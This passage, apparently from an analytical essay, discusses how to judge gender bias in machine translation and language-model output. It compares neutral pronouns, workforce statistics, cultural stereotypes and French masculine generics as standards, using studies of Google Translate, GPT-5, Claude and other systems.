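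On this view, any system that regularly translates *ő egy orvos* as "he is a doctor" has a bias, because the Hungarian doesn't specify the doctor's gender and the system does. A system that chose pronouns to match census figures would also have a bias. We then have to ask whether the system needs a bias at all and, if it does, whether the one it has is good. Johnson concludes that biases emerge where a neutral stance between the options is untenable. In English, a system can often stay neutral by using "they".

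The neutral sense of "bias" has critics. Rudolph and colleagues object that the functional view would count good science as biased, as when a chemist infers from one sample of bismuth that all bismuth melts at 271 degrees Celsius. Kelly also allows a harmless sense, in which a coin can be biased, but Berker (2025) argues against it in *Comments on Kelly*. In *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, Edenberg and Wood (2023) worry that if every deviation from a standard is a bias, nobody can eliminate bias, and a company can dismiss a complaint about injustice as a misunderstanding of statistics.

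*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, by contrast, argues that calling an algorithm biased in a guideline or a campaign is a demand that others act, and that such a demand is legitimate only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. In its view, most accounts of algorithmic bias fail that test because they rely on disputed ideas about equality. The test is so strict that a society that applied it everywhere would have few rules, but it does suggest looking for a standard that people with different politics could share. Far more people will accept the complaint that "the system added something that the author did not write" than the claim that "the system should help to make the professions more equal".

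### What the camera should point at

Deery and Bailey use "accurate" in two ways when they discuss translation. They say the translation of the sentence about the obedient wife has to be accurate in the most obvious sense, which is being true to the source text. They also report that Google Translate turned "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into correct Turkish, then translated the Turkish back into English with "She is a nurse." They call this output incorrect and biased, but add that "she" is still descriptively accurate about how people talk about nurses.

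Their theory can accommodate this, since it allows a system to be accurate in one respect and inaccurate in another. But it matters more that a translation is faithful to the sentence than that it reflects usage, which is at most a guide to what the sentence means. Nobody would excuse the mistake about John's brother by pointing out that most nurses are women.

Deery and Bailey say that, without any context, either "he" or "she" is an acceptable translation in the Turkish sentence *o bir doktor*. By the standard of the camera, this is too generous. A camera that photographed someone from behind and filled in the likeliest face would produce a more complete picture, and the face might even be right. It would still be a bad camera because it added something that wasn't in front of the lens, which is much the same fault as the iBlur's removal of something that was. "He is a doctor" similarly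 adds a gender, while "they are a doctor" leaves it as open as the Turkish does.

If that is correct, a neutral output can represent the source more accurately than a gendered one, so choosing it need not mean sacrificing accuracy to promote a better world. Someone who prefers "he" because most doctors are men and someone who prefers "they" because the author gave no gender may both be applying a descriptive standard but disagree about what a translation describes. An evaluator can favour neutral outputs without holding any view about equality between men and women.

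The same reasoning counts against neutral wording when the author did give a gender. Deery and Bailey borrow an example from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, about a couple who own two of everything, "his car and her car, his towels and her towels". Google Translate rendered the cars in French as *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which lost the point of the remark because a French possessive agrees with the thing owned, not the owner. A translator who replaced every "she" in a woman's biography with "they" would be using an iBlur, since the change would hide a gender the author gave. A translation that is faithful to the text specifies gender exactly where the author did.

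It is also harder to achieve than the photograph suggests. Hungarian has no gendered pronouns, so *ő* attracts no attention. An English speaker who says "they are a doctor" has passed over two more common pronouns, and a listener may infer that the speaker doesn't know the doctor's gender, wants to conceal it, or is talking about someone who is neither a man nor a woman. "They" leaves gender open but may imply something the Hungarian doesn't, much as Jakobson's "either two or more than two brothers" adds a puzzling precision that the original lacks. Readers who use singular "they" every day will notice this less. A translator with a whole paragraph to work on can sometimes avoid the implication by repeating "the doctor" or rewording the sentence.

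### The case for the likeliest reading

Supporters of "he" have a better argument than the makeup of the workforce. They can say that readers usually want to know what the speaker meant, in the words an English speaker would have used, rather than how the original sentence was built. A Hungarian who says *ő egy orvos* usually has a particular person in mind and knows whether it is a man or a woman. In English, the same speaker would have said "he" or "she" without thinking, and probably not "they", so a translator who aims at natural English should pick whichever of "he" and "she" is likelier.

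This argument has force, because translators routinely ask how a native speaker would have put something. But it doesn't distinguish what the speaker meant from what she knew. She probably also knew roughly how old the doctor was, and no translator would add a likely age. English normally calls for a gender and not for an age, so the translator has a reason to look for the doctor's gender, but that reason is not evidence of what the gender is. The word *ő* means the same thing whoever the person is, so it supports "he" no more than "she", and a translator who chooses "he" is making a prediction about the doctor.

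A prediction can still be worth making if mistakes are cheap. Let *p* be the probability that the likelier gender is right, *w* the cost of giving someone the wrong gender, and *a* the cost of an awkward neutral wording. A guess costs (1 − *p*) × *w* on average, and the neutral wording costs *a* every time. The guess is therefore better when

(1 − *p*) × *w* < *a*

If *p* is 0.7, the guess is better only when a wrong gender is less than about 3.3 times as bad as an awkward sentence. If *p* is 0.95, the guess is better whenever a wrong gender is less than 20 times as bad. For readers who find "they" natural, *a* is close to zero and guessing is hardly ever worthwhile. In a language where avoiding gender takes a clumsy paraphrase, *a* is larger and guessing is worthwhile more often.

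The calculation leaves out how errors are divided between men and women. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* discusses a purely descriptive kind of bias, which an algorithm has if its predictions are more accurate for one group than for another. A system that always writes "he" is as biased as possible in this sense, because it is right about every man and wrong about every woman. If it wrote "he" 70 percent of the time at random, it would be right about 70 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. If it wrote "he" half the time, it would be right about half of each group. A neutral output doesn't predict gender, so it gets nobody's gender wrong.

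Readers notice an awkward sentence and can allow for it, but they can't tell when a "he" is a guess, because it looks the same as one the author wrote.

### Whether the purpose can decide

The costs depend on what someone wants the translation for, so perhaps its purpose should decide what it is faithful to. Kelly's account allows for this, because a person's role can determine which norm applies. In his example, cited in Public Discourse's review of his book, a judge who is convinced of the defendant's guilt before the trial is biased, but a witness who is convinced because she saw the crime is not. The review adds that a lifeguard owes equal concern to every child in the pool, while a parent has a special duty to her own. A translator's task might similarly determine which norm applies.

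How much an added gender matters depends on what the translation is for. If a hospital receives a report about a patient from abroad and the original gives no gender, an invented "she" could lead staff to the wrong file, while stiff prose would do them no harm. A sociologist studying how Hungarians write about professions needs translations without added gender even more, since each guess would corrupt the data. Someone reading a message about where to meet a doctor mainly needs the time and place, so a natural-sounding guess will rarely do much damage. A literary translator may reasonably give a minor character a gender for the sake of the prose, preferably after asking the author, unless the author left it open on purpose.

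A public translation tool is a harder case, because the system usually has no information about why someone entered a sentence. The same words may end up in a chat or in a medical file. The developer has to choose one default for all these uses and weigh a few serious mistakes against many slightly awkward sentences. Appealing to "the purpose of translation" doesn't help the developer choose, since translation has many purposes.

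Purposes can also conflict. The user may want fluent text quickly, while the doctor in the sentence, who never asked for a translation, has an interest in not being wrongly described as a man. Letting the user's purpose alone decide means ignoring the doctor's interest, which is itself a judgement about whose interests matter. Some descriptions of the purpose also assume the answer. For example, an evaluator who says that a translation should read as native speakers write has already chosen faithfulness to usage, while one who says that it should convey exactly what the author wrote has already chosen faithfulness to the text.

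The purpose of a translation therefore settles some cases, but the rest require a value judgement, and evaluators often don't state theirs. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues examined 146 papers on bias in language systems, eight of them on machine translation. They found that 32 percent of the papers had no apparent moral or social motivation, and some of these treated bias only as a performance problem. Even papers on the same task used "bias" to mean different things, and the survey's examples include two on translation. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to explain which behaviour is harmful, to whom, how and why, even if the answer seems obvious.

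An evaluator of Hungarian-to-English translation might write that translating *ő* as "he" is an error when the text gives no gender, because readers will assume the author specified a man and because most of the people misgendered will be women. Someone who would rather have pronouns match the proportions of men and women in the workforce should explain which workforce, why its proportions should decide one person's gender, and why the people the system misgenders should accept the result.

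## Measuring outputs against workforce statistics

An evaluator who thinks translations should reflect who does a job needs to know how often the system makes the person in that job a man or a woman, and how many men and women do the work. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) made an early large-scale comparison of this kind in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. They took 1,019 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, put each into a sentence like *ő egy orvos* in 12 languages, including Hungarian, Turkish, Japanese and Swahili, and used Google Translate to translate the sentences into English.

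Averaged over jobs and languages, 11.76 percent of the outputs had a feminine pronoun, 58.93 percent a masculine one and 15.94 percent a neutral one. The rest had no identifiable pronoun. In the United States, women made up 35.94 percent of the workers in the same jobs, also averaged over jobs. This comparison is slightly unfair because neutral and unidentified outputs lower the feminine figure. Among the outputs with "he" or "she", the feminine share was about 17 percent, still less than half the share of women in the jobs.

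Prates and colleagues assumed that a translation tool "should reflect at most the inequality existent in society". The words "at most" make the workforce share a limit on how lopsided the outputs may be, not a target. They reasoned that a tool learns from what people have written, so it will inevitably keep some of their bias. In the same passage, they also called it "a valid aim" to build tools that preserve a text's neutrality when the target language allows it, as English does.

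Their test does not quite fit these assumptions. It finds bias only when the system uses the masculine more often than men's share of the workforce would justify, so a system that translated every engineer as a woman would pass. A system that always wrote "they" would produce no feminine pronouns and would look worse than Google Translate in the main comparison, even though they call its aim valid. An evaluator should therefore report neutral outputs separately and compare only the rest with workforce statistics.

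The averages also hide differences between languages and between jobs. About 34 percent of the outputs from Hungarian and Finnish were feminine, close to the US share of women, compared with under 3 percent from Turkish and none from Japanese. But a system can match the overall share and still get most individual jobs wrong, for instance by turning nurses into men and an equal number of engineers into women. Across the 12 languages, Google Translate used feminine pronouns for 25 percent of healthcare support jobs, in which 87 percent of US workers were women, and for 8.6 percent of construction jobs, in which 3 percent were. Prates and colleagues report no correlation between the share of women in a job and the share of feminine pronouns. Even so, healthcare and education, which employ many women, had the highest shares of feminine pronouns among the study's broad job groups, at about 23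 percent each.

One of the paper's examples shows why an evaluator has to check the source text first. For "nurse" the paper uses the Hungarian *ápolónő*, which ends in *nő*, the word for "woman". The translation "she's a nurse" is therefore correct, and is no evidence of how the system guesses gender.

### The Hungarian study

Farkas and Németh used 742 Hungarian job titles, excluding any that reveal a person's gender. They translated these in April 2020 with Google Translate's document translation feature, which gave one pronoun per sentence. The pronoun was "he" for 79 percent of the jobs. They compared each pronoun with the gender of most workers in that job, using the 2011 Hungarian census and US labour figures from the same year.

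| | Hungarian statistics | US statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs given the wrong pronoun | 35% | 44% |
| Jobs with mostly women that got "he" | 67% | 73% |
| Jobs with mostly men that got "she" | 14% | 22% |

"Wrong" here means only that the pronoun doesn't match the gender of most workers in that job. The main finding, shown in the second and third rows, is that the system was wrong in both directions, but far more often about jobs that women mostly do.

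A system that always wrote "he" would be wrong only for the jobs in which women were the majority. The percentages imply that these were about 40 percent of the jobs by the Hungarian statistics and about 43 percent by the US ones. Google Translate was wrong for 35 percent by the Hungarian statistics, only about five points better than always writing "he", and it did no better than that by the US statistics. These results give very little support to the claim that its pronouns in 2020 reflected the labour market.

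Farkas and Németh also found that adding "good", "very good", "bad" or "very bad" before the job title changed the pronoun for 5 to 12 percent of the jobs, nearly always from "she" to "he". With "very bad", the share of "she" fell from 21 to 9 percent. Labour statistics don't separate good workers from bad ones, so under the workforce standard the pronoun should be the same in each version. Even dropping the Hungarian article *egy* or starting with a capital letter could change the result. A figure like 35 percent describes how a system handles only one sentence pattern, so a careful test needs several.

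### Scoring the size of an error

Counting wrong pronouns gives a mistake the same weight whether 51 or 99 percent of a job's workers are women. Farkas and Németh therefore also calculate how bad each choice is, by comparing the system with the best possible system that always uses the same pronoun for a given job.

Suppose that 60 percent of the people in a job are women and 40 percent are men. A system that always writes "she" misrepresents the 40 men in every hundred workers, which counts as 40 error points. This is the optimal error, *Eo*, because always writing "he" would misrepresent 60. If the system under test writes "he", its own error, *Et*, is 60. The score is the extra error as a proportion of the optimal error:

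*B* = (*Et* − *Eo*) / *Eo* = (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5

The system is then 50 percent more biased than the best possible one. If it had written "she", *Et* would have been 40 and *B* zero. In Hungary, 73 percent of statisticians were women, but Google Translate wrote "he" and so scored (73 − 27) / 27, or 1.7.

Dividing by *Eo* causes the problem. Let *q* be the share of workers of the less common gender. A wrong pronoun has an error of 1 − *q* and the right one has an error of *q*, so the score for a wrong pronoun is (1 − 2*q*) / *q*, or 1/*q* − 2, which grows without limit as *q* approaches zero.

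| Majority in the job | Extra error, in points | Score *B* |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 80 | 8 |
| 99% | 98 | 98 |
| 99.9% | 99.8 | 998 |
| 100% | 100 | undefined |

A wrong pronoun is hardly any worse for a job that is 99.9 percent men than for one that is 99 percent men, but its score is ten times as high. The highest score in the Hungarian comparison was 173.44, for a job where about one worker in 175 belonged to the less common gender. The median among the wrongly translated jobs was only 1.01, which corresponds to a job where about two thirds of workers are the same gender.

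A few extreme jobs can therefore dominate an average. Farkas and Németh found that the building industry had the highest average bias of any sector, and that the bias was against men. This is probably because the system wrote "she" for a few trades whose workers are almost all men. The extra error in points, *Et* − *Eo*, avoids this problem because it never exceeds 100. It also remains defined when a job has workers of only one gender.

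### Majority choice and proportional choice

A system with a perfect score of zero would still not reproduce the workforce. For a job that is 60 percent women, it would write "she" every time. Farkas and Németh acknowledge this and describe another ideal, a probabilistic translator that writes "she" at random in 60 percent of cases. They judge Google Translate by the first ideal because it gave one fixed answer per sentence, so it could not have met the second.

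The two ideals serve different aims. Majority choice makes as few wrong guesses about individuals as possible. Proportional choice makes the outputs as a whole look like the workforce, at the price of more wrong guesses. For sentences about 100 workers in this job, 60 women and 40 men, the expected results are:

| | Majority choice | Proportional choice |
|---|---|---|
| "She" in the outputs | 100 | 60 |
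| Men translated as "she" | 40 | 24 |
| Women translated as "he" | 0 | 24 |
| Wrong guesses in total | 40 | 48 |

Proportional choice gets eight more people wrong but divides the mistakes equally between men and women. A system that has to guess from the job title alone can make the fewest mistakes and also match the overall shares of men and women only if the job is evenly split or everyone in it has the same gender.

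This is a problem for Farkas and Németh, who define machine bias as an amplification of the existing segregation between men's and women's jobs. Always choosing the majority gender amplifies that segregation as much as possible. If men held 60 percent of the positions in every occupation, the translator they call optimal would write "he" in every sentence, and women would disappear from the translations despite holding 40 percent of the positions. The score would show no bias in this translator, even though it is heavily biased by their definition. The 2022 journal version of the study replaced "optimal" in the title with "real-world oriented", which is more accurate because it describes what the translator draws on without implying that its choices are the best ones.

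A measure from Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tests for proportional choice instead. They call it GRAPE and calculate it separately for masculine and feminine forms:

GRAPE = (share in the outputs − share in the reference distribution) / share in the reference distribution

A score of 0 means that the system uses a form as often as it appears in the reference distribution, and 1 means twice as often. If a system always writes "she" for the 60:40 job, its feminine score is (1 − 0.6) / 0.6, or 0.67, and its masculine score is −1, the lowest possible. The same outputs therefore pass one test against the workforce and fail another, even though both tests use the same statistics.

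Proportional choice also has practical drawbacks. The system would have to choose each person's gender at random once and keep it throughout the text, or a doctor might change from "he" to "she" between paragraphs. Two people who translated the same letter could get different genders for the same doctor. Someone who reads only one translation does not benefit from a balance across thousands of others.

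Instead of judging a single output, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, draw 128 random translations of each sentence to see how a model divides its probability among them. They hold that an ideal model would give both genders equal probability when the source leaves gender open, which rules out workforce shares as the standard. But an evaluator who accepts workforce shares could use the same technique to check whether a model that always writes "he" for a job has learned a 60:40 split or a 99:1 split.

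### What recent tests found

In 2025, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested how six systems, including Google Translate and the language model Claude 3.5, translated 9,805 English texts into French and Greek. The texts mention people's occupations but not their gender, and they cover all 436 groups in an international classification of occupations. The reference gender distributions came from French and Greek labour force surveys between 2011 and 2023.

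All six systems overused masculine forms relative to workforce statistics. The masculine score ranged from 0.63 to 0.90 in French and from 0.38 to 0.72 in Greek, where the highest score means masculine forms appeared nearly twice as often as expected from those statistics. Claude 3.5 scored 0.83 in French and 0.67 in Greek, slightly better than Google Translate's 0.89 and 0.72.

The systems also tended to use one gender for each job. On average, they used the same gender in every text for 293 of the 436 occupational groups, and only about 30 groups had a split between 30:70 and 70:30. Systems that always chose the majority gender in each group would be similarly consistent, but these systems often chose the other gender. Most made administrative secretaries masculine in over 80 percent of the French translations, although more than 90 percent of that group in France were women in 2023.

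*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested translation systems, including newer models, on 1,827 sentences in Basque, which has no grammatical gender. The systems translated the sentences into Spanish and French. For each system, the study calculated the correlation between the share of women in a job, based on Basque public employment service statistics for July 2025, and the share of feminine translations for that job. A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 is none.

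| System | Into Spanish | Into French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.487 | 0.424 |
| Google Translate | 0.390 | 0.359 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.259 | 0.275 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.191 | 0.166 |

For translation into Spanish, GPT-5 had the highest correlation of the 15 systems tested. Training on Basque text appeared to raise the correlation. Latxa, a version of the Llama model adapted to Basque, reached 0.409, compared with 0.215 for the Llama model of the same size.

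A correlation shows whether feminine forms become more common as the share of women rises, but not whether they are common enough. A system that used the feminine for 10 percent of people in an all-female job, 5 percent in an evenly split job and none in an all-male job would have a correlation of 1 but would still translate almost everyone as a man. Murillo and colleagues therefore also used GRAPE and found that every system favoured the masculine. Nursing was the only job for which several systems consistently used mostly feminine forms.

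The results also show that GRAPE shares the weakness of the Hungarian score. In Spanish, housekeepers, 96.5 percent of whom are women, had an average masculine score of 23.4, and tailors, 92.7 percent of whom are women, scored 12.4. These scores correspond to masculine translations for about 85 percent of the housekeepers and about 98 percent of the tailors. Tailors were made masculine more often but scored about half as high because the reference data has a larger share of men among tailors. The published figures need some caution, since the score for cashiers, 6.9, is slightly higher than the formula allows for a job that is 13.2 percent men.

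These masculine forms are harder to interpret than an English "he". Murillo and colleagues link them to the grammar of Spanish and French, where the masculine is the unmarked form. When *el recepcionista* refers to a person of unknown gender, a reader may take it as a masculine generic. In that case, the form reflects a grammatical rule, and comparing it with the share of receptionists who are men is misleading. The workforce comparison makes more sense for English pronouns, since few readers now take "he is a receptionist" to include women.

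Language models can overrepresent women as well as men. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked OLMo 3, a small open model, for English stories about people in 15 jobs, using prompts that didn't state gender. The model made a larger share of the characters women than US figures for 2025 show in those jobs, except in the most male-dominated ones, such as carpentry. Each training stage after the first made women more common. By the last stage, the odds that a character was a woman were 3.14 times those of the original model, enough to turn an even split into 76 percent women.

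Writing a story is a different task from translating, so this doesn't show that OLMo 3 would translate in the same way. But it does show why a test should measure departures in both directions, since a model that made too many people women would pass the one-sided test of 2018. Gadhia and colleagues say they use the labour figures as a reference point and do not think that models should match them.

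*Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) presents a test of translation from German that uses labour statistics only to label jobs as stereotypically male or female. The German sentences already give each person's gender, so an evaluator can check whether a system makes more mistakes about a female manager than about a female cleaner without claiming that outputs should match any workforce.

### Whose workforce

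The Hungarian study needed both US and Hungarian workforce statistics because a translation involves two countries. Farkas and Németh justify each set by the data Google Translate learned from. It first learned from United Nations and European Parliament texts, many of them probably written in English, which supports using US figures. Since 2014 it had also learned from its users' contributions, which makes Hungarian figures reasonable too.

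This reasoning helps explain a system's choices, but not what they should match. If "he" or "she" is a guess about the doctor in the sentence, the relevant workforce is the doctor's own. For a Hungarian letter about a local clinic, that is Hungary's workforce, whatever the target language, and for a Hungarian news report about a hospital in Ohio, it is the American one. The source country is thus a better default than the target country, but only because people more often write about their own surroundings. When several countries share the target language, the evaluator also has to pick one, as Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues did in choosing France to represent French and Greece to represent Greek.

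The choice of reference distribution can change how a system is judged even when its behaviour stays the same. Google Translate was more one-sided in Greek, where it used masculine forms for 98.5 percent of people, than in French, where it used them for about 96 percent. Yet its masculine score was better in Greek (0.72) than in French (0.89). The scores imply that men made up about 57 percent of the Greek reference distribution and 51 percent of the French one. Greek employment was more unequal, so fewer of the masculine forms counted against the system.

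Some jobs are done mostly by women in one country and mostly by men in another. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed people about which gender usually does various jobs in their country. Americans described secretaries as mostly women, while Indians described them as mostly men. The Indian answers correlated strongly with official statistics for five formal jobs, including secretary (0.89), but much less across all 12 jobs in the survey (0.42). Kazemi and colleagues attribute the gap to official surveys undercounting women in informal work. An evaluator who relies on official figures for informal jobs may therefore penalize a system for accurate output.

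It is also unclear how much of the gap between 35 and 44 percent in the Hungarian study comes from real differences between the two countries. The US statistics covered 239 job categories and the Hungarian ones 485, partly because the US bureau published no shares for categories with fewer than 50,000 workers. The two percentages therefore describe different sets of jobs. A fairer comparison would use only the jobs that both countries' statistics cover.

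Categories can also be too broad. The Hungarian census groups dancers and choreographers into one category, which is 58 percent women. Google Translate wrote "she" for a dancer and "he" for a choreographer, and Farkas and Németh had to count "he" as wrong, although the census gives no separate figure for choreographers. When a job has no figure of its own, an evaluator should at least mark the result as uncertain.

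### The people in jobs and the people in texts

Even current, detailed figures for the right country describe everyone who does a job, while a translation system deals with the people someone writes about. The two groups can differ a great deal. Kazemi and colleagues cite an analysis of feature films from several countries in which women were 15.7 percent of the doctors, 5.9 percent of the professors and 77.8 percent of the nurses. A system that translated film dialogue and matched the share of women among real professors would give many male characters the wrong pronoun.

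The source language's vocabulary can widen the gap. In Hungarian, *színész* can mean an actor of either gender, but *színésznő* means only an actress. Suppose half of all actors are women and writers call 80 percent of the women *színésznő*. Of every 100 actors, writers then call 50 men and 10 women *színész*, so 83 percent of the people called *színész* are men. Farkas and Németh left this pair out of their list because *színész* is more common for men. The same skew can appear for any job where writers tend to mention that a worker is a woman.

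The main argument for workforce statistics is that guesses in line with them will most often be right, but accuracy depends on the shares of men and women among the people whom the texts mention without giving their gender. Nobody routinely collects those figures, and for doctors and professors in films they would probably include a much higher share of men than the workforce does. Anyone who wants the fewest wrong guesses should still be willing to use them and choose the majority gender each time. Critics who object that this would hide the women who do these jobs want translations to give a fair picture of society, so they should ask for genders to be chosen in proportion to their shares of the workforce.

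## Measuring outputs against a culture's beliefs and conventions

When writers describe nurses, they usually rely on their beliefs about nurses and their language's conventions for referring to them, rather than on census data. Translation systems learn from this writing, so an evaluator could compare their outputs with a culture's beliefs or linguistic conventions instead of the gender makeup of its workforce.

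Farkas and Németh compared outputs with people's beliefs. They asked about 100 of their Hungarian job titles in an online survey of 1,000 people representing the country's adults. Each person rated 20 jobs from 1 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), so every job had 200 raters. Strong opinions counted for more than weak ones. An answer of 1 or 6 scored 2.5 points, 2 or 5 scored 1.5, and 3 or 4 scored 0.5.

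masculinity score = points from answers 1 to 3 ÷ points from all answers

Carpenters scored 98 percent, because 446.5 of their 454 points came from answers 1 to 3. By this standard, a system should use "he" for jobs that score above 50 percent and "she" for jobs that score below it.

Judged by respondents' views of the jobs, Google Translate chose the wrong pronoun for 20 percent of them, compared with 30 percent when judged by Hungarian workforce statistics. In 17 of the 20 cases, it wrote "he" for a job that respondents saw as feminine. It did this for half of the feminine jobs, but wrote "she" for only 4.5 percent of the masculine ones. These figures imply about 34 feminine jobs and 66 masculine ones, so always writing "he" would have produced about 34 errors. Google Translate's error rate was 14 points lower than that, a larger lead than the five points it had when judged by the census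 on the full list of jobs. Its pronouns did reflect what Hungarians think of jobs, although it leaned heavily towards the masculine.

Farkas and Németh find this plausible because training text records how people see jobs rather than who holds them, and because perceptions change later than the labour market. The 100 jobs were not a representative sample of the full list, so the size of the gap may differ for other jobs.

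The questionnaire had no neutral answer, so someone who thought a job had no gender still had to lean one way, much as English pushes a translator towards "he" or "she". Some respondents complained that masculine and feminine jobs no longer exist. The weights can also override a majority. If 60 people call a job somewhat feminine and 20 call it very masculine, the job counts as masculine by 50 points to 30.

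Only 20 percent of respondents said they had based their answer on the proportions of men and women in the job. The other two reasons offered were personality traits and physical abilities. The preprint reports 30 and 47 percent for these but labels both figures "physical abilities", so it is unclear which belongs to which. Either way, about three quarters of respondents judged a job by the kind of person they thought it needed.

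### Whether agreeing with a stereotype is good performance

One argument for counting a match with a culture's beliefs as good performance is that it preserves what the reader pictures. A Hungarian who reads *ő egy ápoló* ("he/she is a nurse") probably pictures a woman. An English reader who sees "she" will picture a woman too, while "he" might surprise them in a way the original would not. Authors also tend to share their readers' beliefs. Women make up a smaller share of doctors in films than in real life, so in a screenplay a stereotype may predict a character's gender better than census data.

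The case against matching a culture's beliefs is that a reader's picture of a person is provisional. If the next Hungarian sentence mentions the nurse's beard, a reader of the original changes the picture, but someone who has read "she" in the translation has a contradiction to explain. The survey answers don't support a guess about an individual either, since a respondent who calls carpentry masculine because it takes strength isn't describing any particular carpenter. Where opinion differs from the makeup of the workforce, as Farkas and Németh found for shoemakers, a system that follows opinion will misgender more of the people who do the job.

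The case against measuring outputs this way is stronger. Even a text that depends on a stereotype usually needs a translation that doesn't state it. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because "he is my son", although the boy's father has just died. The riddle works because the listener assumes the surgeon is a man, and a translator who wrote "he" for the surgeon would ruin it. When a system has to guess a fictional character's gender, the proper test is whether the guess matches the gender the author had in mind, and a survey is only a substitute for that information. Agreement with a survey still helps an evaluator tell a system that makes stereotyped choices from one that writes "he" for everybody.

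### When a masculine form is part of the message

Conventions of language raise a different problem, because the same masculine form can be generic in one sentence and specific in the next. Doyen and Todirascu (2026), in *Man Made Language Models?*, give the French example *Un athlète doit s'entraîner régulièrement pour progresser* ("An athlete needs to train regularly to progress"). The masculine article *un* is generic here, because the sentence is about athletes of any gender. In *Cet étudiant a participé à l'atelier* ("This student took part in the workshop"), the masculine refers to one particular student and shows that he is a man. An English translator would be right to continue the sentence about the student with "he", but using "he" for the athlete turns a feature of French grammar into a statement that many English readers will take to be about men.

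One way to tell whether a masculine form is part of the message is to ask what else the writer could have written. Using the masculine for a mixed group conveys nothing about gender if it was the only ordinary option, but the choice may mean something if an equally ordinary alternative existed. The ordinary options change over time. A French university that wrote *les étudiants* in 1950 was following the usual practice. One that writes it today, when others write *les étudiantes et les étudiants*, may be taking a position or just keeping an old template.

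The surrounding text can also make a gendered form matter. In 1791 Olympe de Gouges answered France's Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen with a Declaration of the Rights of Woman and of the Female Citizen. Her title depends on the word *homme* ("man") in the earlier one. Translating *homme* as "human being" would hide what she was replying to.

Readers often take masculine generics to mean men. Doyen and Todirascu describe a 2008 experiment by Pascal Gygax and colleagues, who showed English, French and German speakers plural nouns such as "social workers" and asked whether a sentence about some of the women, or some of the men, was a sensible continuation. English speakers' answers followed gender stereotypes. French and German speakers, who had read masculine plurals, leaned towards men even for roles that people associate with women. Kim and colleagues (2022) found that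 gender-neutral role nouns in French avoided this strong male bias and took no more mental effort to read. Results were similar in Switzerland and Quebec.

A system that translates "the social workers" with a French masculine plural therefore follows the rule but may change what readers imagine. The translation passes if "French convention" means how French people write, but it may fail if the phrase means how they interpret what they read, so anyone judging it by that standard has to choose between the two.

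### What language models write in French

Doyen and Todirascu measured how often language models use masculine generics in French when responding to everyday questions and instructions that don't ask about gender. They didn't test translations, but the models write the same French when they translate.

The researchers first built a database of 16,652 French nouns for people. They then took prompts from four collections and removed those that seemed to concern a particular man, for example because they contained a name or a phrase like "my neighbour". The final set had 4,556 prompts with a masculine generic and 10,000 without one, the latter sampled from a larger set. Six models answered them: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 3. All date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results describe an older generation of models. Because many French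 nouns can mean either a person or a thing (*facteur* is both "postman" and "factor"), the researchers used GPT-4o mini to check whether each noun meant a person in context. Its decisions agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

On average, a masculine generic appeared in 27.57 percent of answers to prompts without one and 78.55 percent of answers to prompts with one. The lower figure is partly due to the many answers that mention no people. Among answers that mention people, roughly 69 to 76 percent contained a masculine generic, and the models did not differ reliably from human writers.

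The rise to 78.55 percent is also hard to interpret. Doyen and Todirascu take it as a sign that users who write masculine generics get more of them back. That is probably partly true, but the two groups of prompts differ in more than grammar. A prompt that contains a masculine generic is about people, so its answer is more likely to be about people too. A cleaner test would ask the same question with and without a masculine generic. *Prompting LLM with gender-inclusive language*, a French study from 2026 that compares different wordings, found that language models do not interpret the masculine as generic, and that inclusive wording reduces the bias towards men in the text they generate.

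The most useful figures for testing conformity to usage are each category's share of all nouns for people. The table gives these shares for the two collections of human answers and for three of the models, in response to prompts without a masculine generic. "Inclusive" covers forms such as *il ou elle* ("he or she"), and "neutral" covers words such as *personne*, whose grammatical gender doesn't depend on who the person is.

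| Who wrote the answers | Masculine generic | Inclusive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Open Assistant project | 64.8% | 0.75% | 19.0% |
| People, French Wikipedia help forum | 60.8% | 0.35% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9% | 0.36% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.5% | 0.84% | 15.2% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 54.2% | 0.28% | 18.0% |

The other three models used the masculine more than one of GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small 3 and less than the other. All six models therefore used masculine generics slightly less than the people did, which is acceptable by a standard based on ordinary written French. Based on the experiments on readers, Doyen and Todirascu nevertheless describe every masculine generic as biased, a normative standard that the same answers fail.

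The comparison with human writers is limited by the quality of the human texts. The Open Assistant collection had only 311 usable pairs of prompts and answers before sampling, and neither collection represents French writing in general. A government office, a left-wing magazine and a sports forum follow different conventions. An evaluator should compare a system with human writing of the kind it will produce and leave out masculine forms that refer to particular men.

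A system can also follow an inclusive convention badly. Llama 3 8B used compact double forms, such as *vendeur(euse)* for a salesman or saleswoman, more often than the other models, but it sometimes formed them incorrectly or attached the endings to words that don't refer to people.

### "Sons" or "children" in Matthew 5:9

The English Bible has long been the subject of a dispute over how to carry gender from one culture into another. In Matthew 5:9, Jesus blesses the peacemakers, who will be called *huioi theou*. *Huioi* is the plural of *huios*, "son". Of the seven English versions shown in BibleRef's *Matthew 5:9*, four, including the English Standard Version (ESV), have "sons of God". The New International Version (NIV), the New Living Translation and the King James Version have "children of God". The King James Version dates from 1611, so "children" cannot be merely a concession to modern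 feminism.

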